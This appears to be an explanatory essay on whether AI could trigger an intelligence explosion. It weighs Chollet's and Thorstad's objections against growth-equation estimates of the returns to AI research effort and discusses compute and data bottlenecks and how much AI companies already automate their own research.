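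He also appealed to experience, observing that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But groups have designed things that no single person has, such as airliners. AI companies employ thousands of people, and an AI doing research wouldn't work alone either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

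Chollet's comparison of self-improving AI with science is a more serious objection. Science is already a kind of self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he argued that scientific progress has been roughly steady while the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

Scientific discoveries don't quickly produce more scientists. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. But once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years. The history of science shows that discoveries get harder to make, but not what happens when each discovery also enlarges the workforce.

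AI has also learned some things without much help from its surroundings. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within three days it was better than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly. It can also run AI experiments, though they are slower and more expensive, but not drug trials. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger for progress in medicine and the physical world than for software.

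In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky quotes a tweet in which Chollet said his essay had met only "braindead arguments and insults" and asked whether this confirmed he was right. Chollet added that the response might just reflect who argues online. The second explanation is better, since people can be rude about a bad argument as easily as about a good one.

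### Growth that needs evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI might come close to the human level. He objects to the further claim that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating but then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

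Thorstad examined the two best-known philosophical defences of the claim that AI could rapidly improve itself. In one of them, Chalmers proposed that design ability rises in step with intelligence, which he called the proportionality thesis. He argued that Turing differed only slightly in intelligence from an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't design computers.

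Bostrom modeled the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty. To get an intelligence explosion, he assumed that the difficulty falls as AI improves, because computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort wasn't constant. Thorstad cites a finding that researchers became 18 times less productive at improving computer chips between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry made up for this by spending far more on research.

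Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom showed that growth would keep accelerating. His own reasons for doubt are less conclusive.

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, and in the 2000s it led to fewer than one (after inflation). This shows that a fixed research effort achieves less and less, but an AI workforce would be growing.
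- **A single bottleneck can slow everything.** In Thorstad's example, a tenth of a process can't be sped up, so the whole can become only ten times faster. But if AI progress became ten times faster, a year's progress would take about five weeks, which is an intelligence explosion by most definitions.
- **Physical limits will stop growth.** They will eventually, but Thorstad doesn't show that AI is close to them.
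- **Exponential growth in computing has led at best to linear growth in performance.** One of his examples is the chess rating, which rises by 400 points whenever a player's odds of winning become ten times better. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had found a plausible one. A year later METR published its time horizon measure, which had grown exponentially since 2019. This shows that performance can look linear or exponential depending on what researchers measure. It doesn't show that AI can keep improving without exponential growth in computing power and research staff, because both grew that way in the same years.

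### When progress fades, holds or accelerates

Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find and the reply about a growing workforce pull in opposite directions. Economists compare them with a simple growth equation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed for a given result. Let *E* be the research effort, for example the number of equally good researchers. Then

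growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time *A* doubles.

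The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Over time, the equation makes *A*^β grow in proportion to the accumulated total of *E*^λ. Doubling *E* throughout multiplies that total by 2^λ and so multiplies *A* by 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings, so *r* = λ/β.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*. Doubling *A* then has three effects.

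1. The workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
2. Ideas become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.
3. Together, these multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

If λ is smaller than β, *r* is below 1 and progress slows with every doubling. If they are equal, *r* is 1 and the pace stays the same. If λ is larger, *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, and this factor is the *q* in the earlier table about generations of AI.

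The next table shows how much depends on *r* when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | halves in about 19 months |
| 1 | the same time | stays the same |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | rises tenfold in about 31 months |
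| 1.39 | 24% less time | rises tenfold in about 17 months |
| 1.9 | 46% less time | rises tenfold in about 9 months |

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates of λ and β across the three fields and got 1.40 and 1.01, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table. If there are no other obstacles, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. After nine doublings, software would be 512 times as efficient, compared with about 14 times in the same time if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

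In the slower rows, software also has to improve much further before the pace reaches ten times today's. It has to become 13 times as efficient if *r* is 1.9, but 100,000 times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. If software can't improve that much, the acceleration will end before the pace has risen tenfold.

### How good the estimates are

The data behind these numbers are poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for *r* is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields and captures little of the work done by the many people at AI companies who train models and don't publish.

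An average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not only on their ratio. If *r* were still 1.39 but λ were 0.7, progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

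Ho and Whitfill also tried a different method, which uses OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers instead of papers. If software efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, *r* is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put growth in efficiency at 1.1 a year, in computing at 1.3 and in staff at 0.85 (as natural logarithms, so 1.1 means about a threefold increase). Because they estimated that computing accounts for 67% of research spending, they gave it a weight of 0.67:

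*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

On this estimate, the feedback loop would slowly fade. The method leaves out everything that OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown more slowly at universities, so including them would probably raise *r*. Their estimates include both 0.96 and 1.9, so sceptics and believers can each cite their work.

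All the estimates may also be too high. AI companies increased their computing power enormously during the period the data cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), work well only with a lot of computing power. If computing power had stayed the same, the same researchers might have improved the software much less.

### Whether computing power would hold AI back

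The simple growth equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill included it by treating research effort as a product of labour and computing power, with exponents of about one-third and two-thirds. If AI doubles the labour but computing power stays the same, effort rises by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). This divides the effective *r* by three, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

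In other formulas, extra labour helps at first but eventually makes almost no difference. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes one in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power matter equally today, a version of this formula is

speed-up = (½ × *L*^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5)

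where *L* is how many times more labour there is than now. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times faster, and a thousand times as much makes it about ten times faster. As *L* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 32. This is a severe bottleneck, since nearly all the extra labour goes to waste, but it still leaves room for an intelligence explosion.

Nobody knows which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power from changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

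According to Chan and colleagues, whether software alone can cause an intelligence explosion depends on how large experiments have to be. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that it can't. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion. But researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. This would be more informative than further argument about which formula is most natural.

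### Data, difficult tasks and training time

A lack of data could also slow AI down. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can instead generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. This may work for much of AI research, where a program can test whether a change makes training faster. It is less likely to work in biology, where checking a result may require a slow, expensive experiment.

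Some research tasks may be hard to automate. In a reply on Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, someone who expects AI to greatly accelerate research thought that AI with superhuman programming skills would make research only about three times faster. Larger gains would require AI that is better than people at research as a whole, including choosing what to try. In one theoretical model of software and hardware research, fast enough automation could still produce explosive growth. But Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

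Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. From the third onwards, each doubling is shorter than a three-month run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. AI developers could get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by training new models faster as their methods improve. There is no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

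Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that researchers have neglected a crucial factor, the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop. In some models, AI's ability becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that this requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential even if the time per round doesn't shrink this way. If each round takes three months and successive rounds improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on, AI will be 64 times better after nine months and 32,768 times better after 15, but its ability will never become infinite.

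There is little evidence either way about these bottlenecks. Computing power is the only one that researchers have tried to measure directly, and their results are mixed. The published data don't justify certainty that a bottleneck will prevent an intelligence explosion or that AI will get around every one.

### How strong the feedback is now

All these calculations apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to make the acceleration *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing power from outside the loop. They test this by multiplying three numbers, and the product has to be above 1.

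1. **How much software improves when research effort grows.** Efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they put this at 1.
2. **How much AI improves when software does.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units.
3. **How much research effort grows when AI improves.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one.

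The third number therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must increase research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points of progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical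 workers reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. Using that figure in their formula would raise the first number to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% they estimated. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Two of them wrote on METR's website in July 2026 that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

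Even a self-sustaining acceleration might affect only some abilities. AI could become very good at speeding up algorithms, where it can quickly check its results, while improving slowly at messier work. The acceleration may also be short. If the only part of the software that AI can improve uses half the computing power, the software as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient.

Revenue could also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower than the software one, and local opposition is already blocking some of the data centres it would need. But someone who correctly doubts that software alone can cause an intelligence explosion could still underestimate how much AI will improve.

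### What AI already does in AI research

AI companies' own figures show AI quickly taking over research work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, and by August it did 26%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

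The companies produced these figures themselves, and most of them measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much sooner they make discoveries. The two can differ a lot. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times faster. At 80% it would be five times faster, and at 99% a hundred times faster. The real effect is more complicated because AI also helps people with the work they still do. But this arithmetic shows why rapid automation may barely change the pace of research for a while and then suddenly increase it a great deal.

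Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its models. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days, and a 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

So far, overall progress in AI has accelerated much less than the use of AI in research. Even Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. METR's time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than it did before, but companies also hired more people and bought far more chips in that period, so we can't tell how much of the speedup is due to AI doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people,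 and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

### Doubting the speed and denying the possibility

There is a respectable case that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. *r* is close to 1 when it is measured with a company's own spending and staff, and well below 1 if computing power is scarce. Companies also already use AI for much of their research, and progress is still fairly steady. A person can make this case without picturing AI as a person or misunderstanding compound growth.

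The view that an intelligence explosion can't happen is much harder to defend. That would require showing that *r* is below 1 on every reasonable estimate, or that some bottleneck will take effect before progress has sped up very much, and nobody has shown either. Thorstad writes that the hypothesis he attacks is so implausible that its falsity should be uncontroversial, but that hypothesis requires AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His arguments do much less to rule out AI progress becoming ten times faster for a year or two. People who consider an intelligence explosion certain would have to show that *r* is above 1 even when computing power is limited.

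Even when the technical arguments for doubt are good, they may not be why a particular person doubts. A researcher may have found the idea ridiculous for years before learning about computing bottlenecks, so the bottlenecks may not be what keeps her doubtful. One way to find out is to ask how her estimate would change if an experiment showed that AI could improve its software without more computing power. If it would hardly change, and she had no other argument, her doubt probably rests on something else. A believer could likewise be asked how far their estimate would fall if the experiment showed the opposite.
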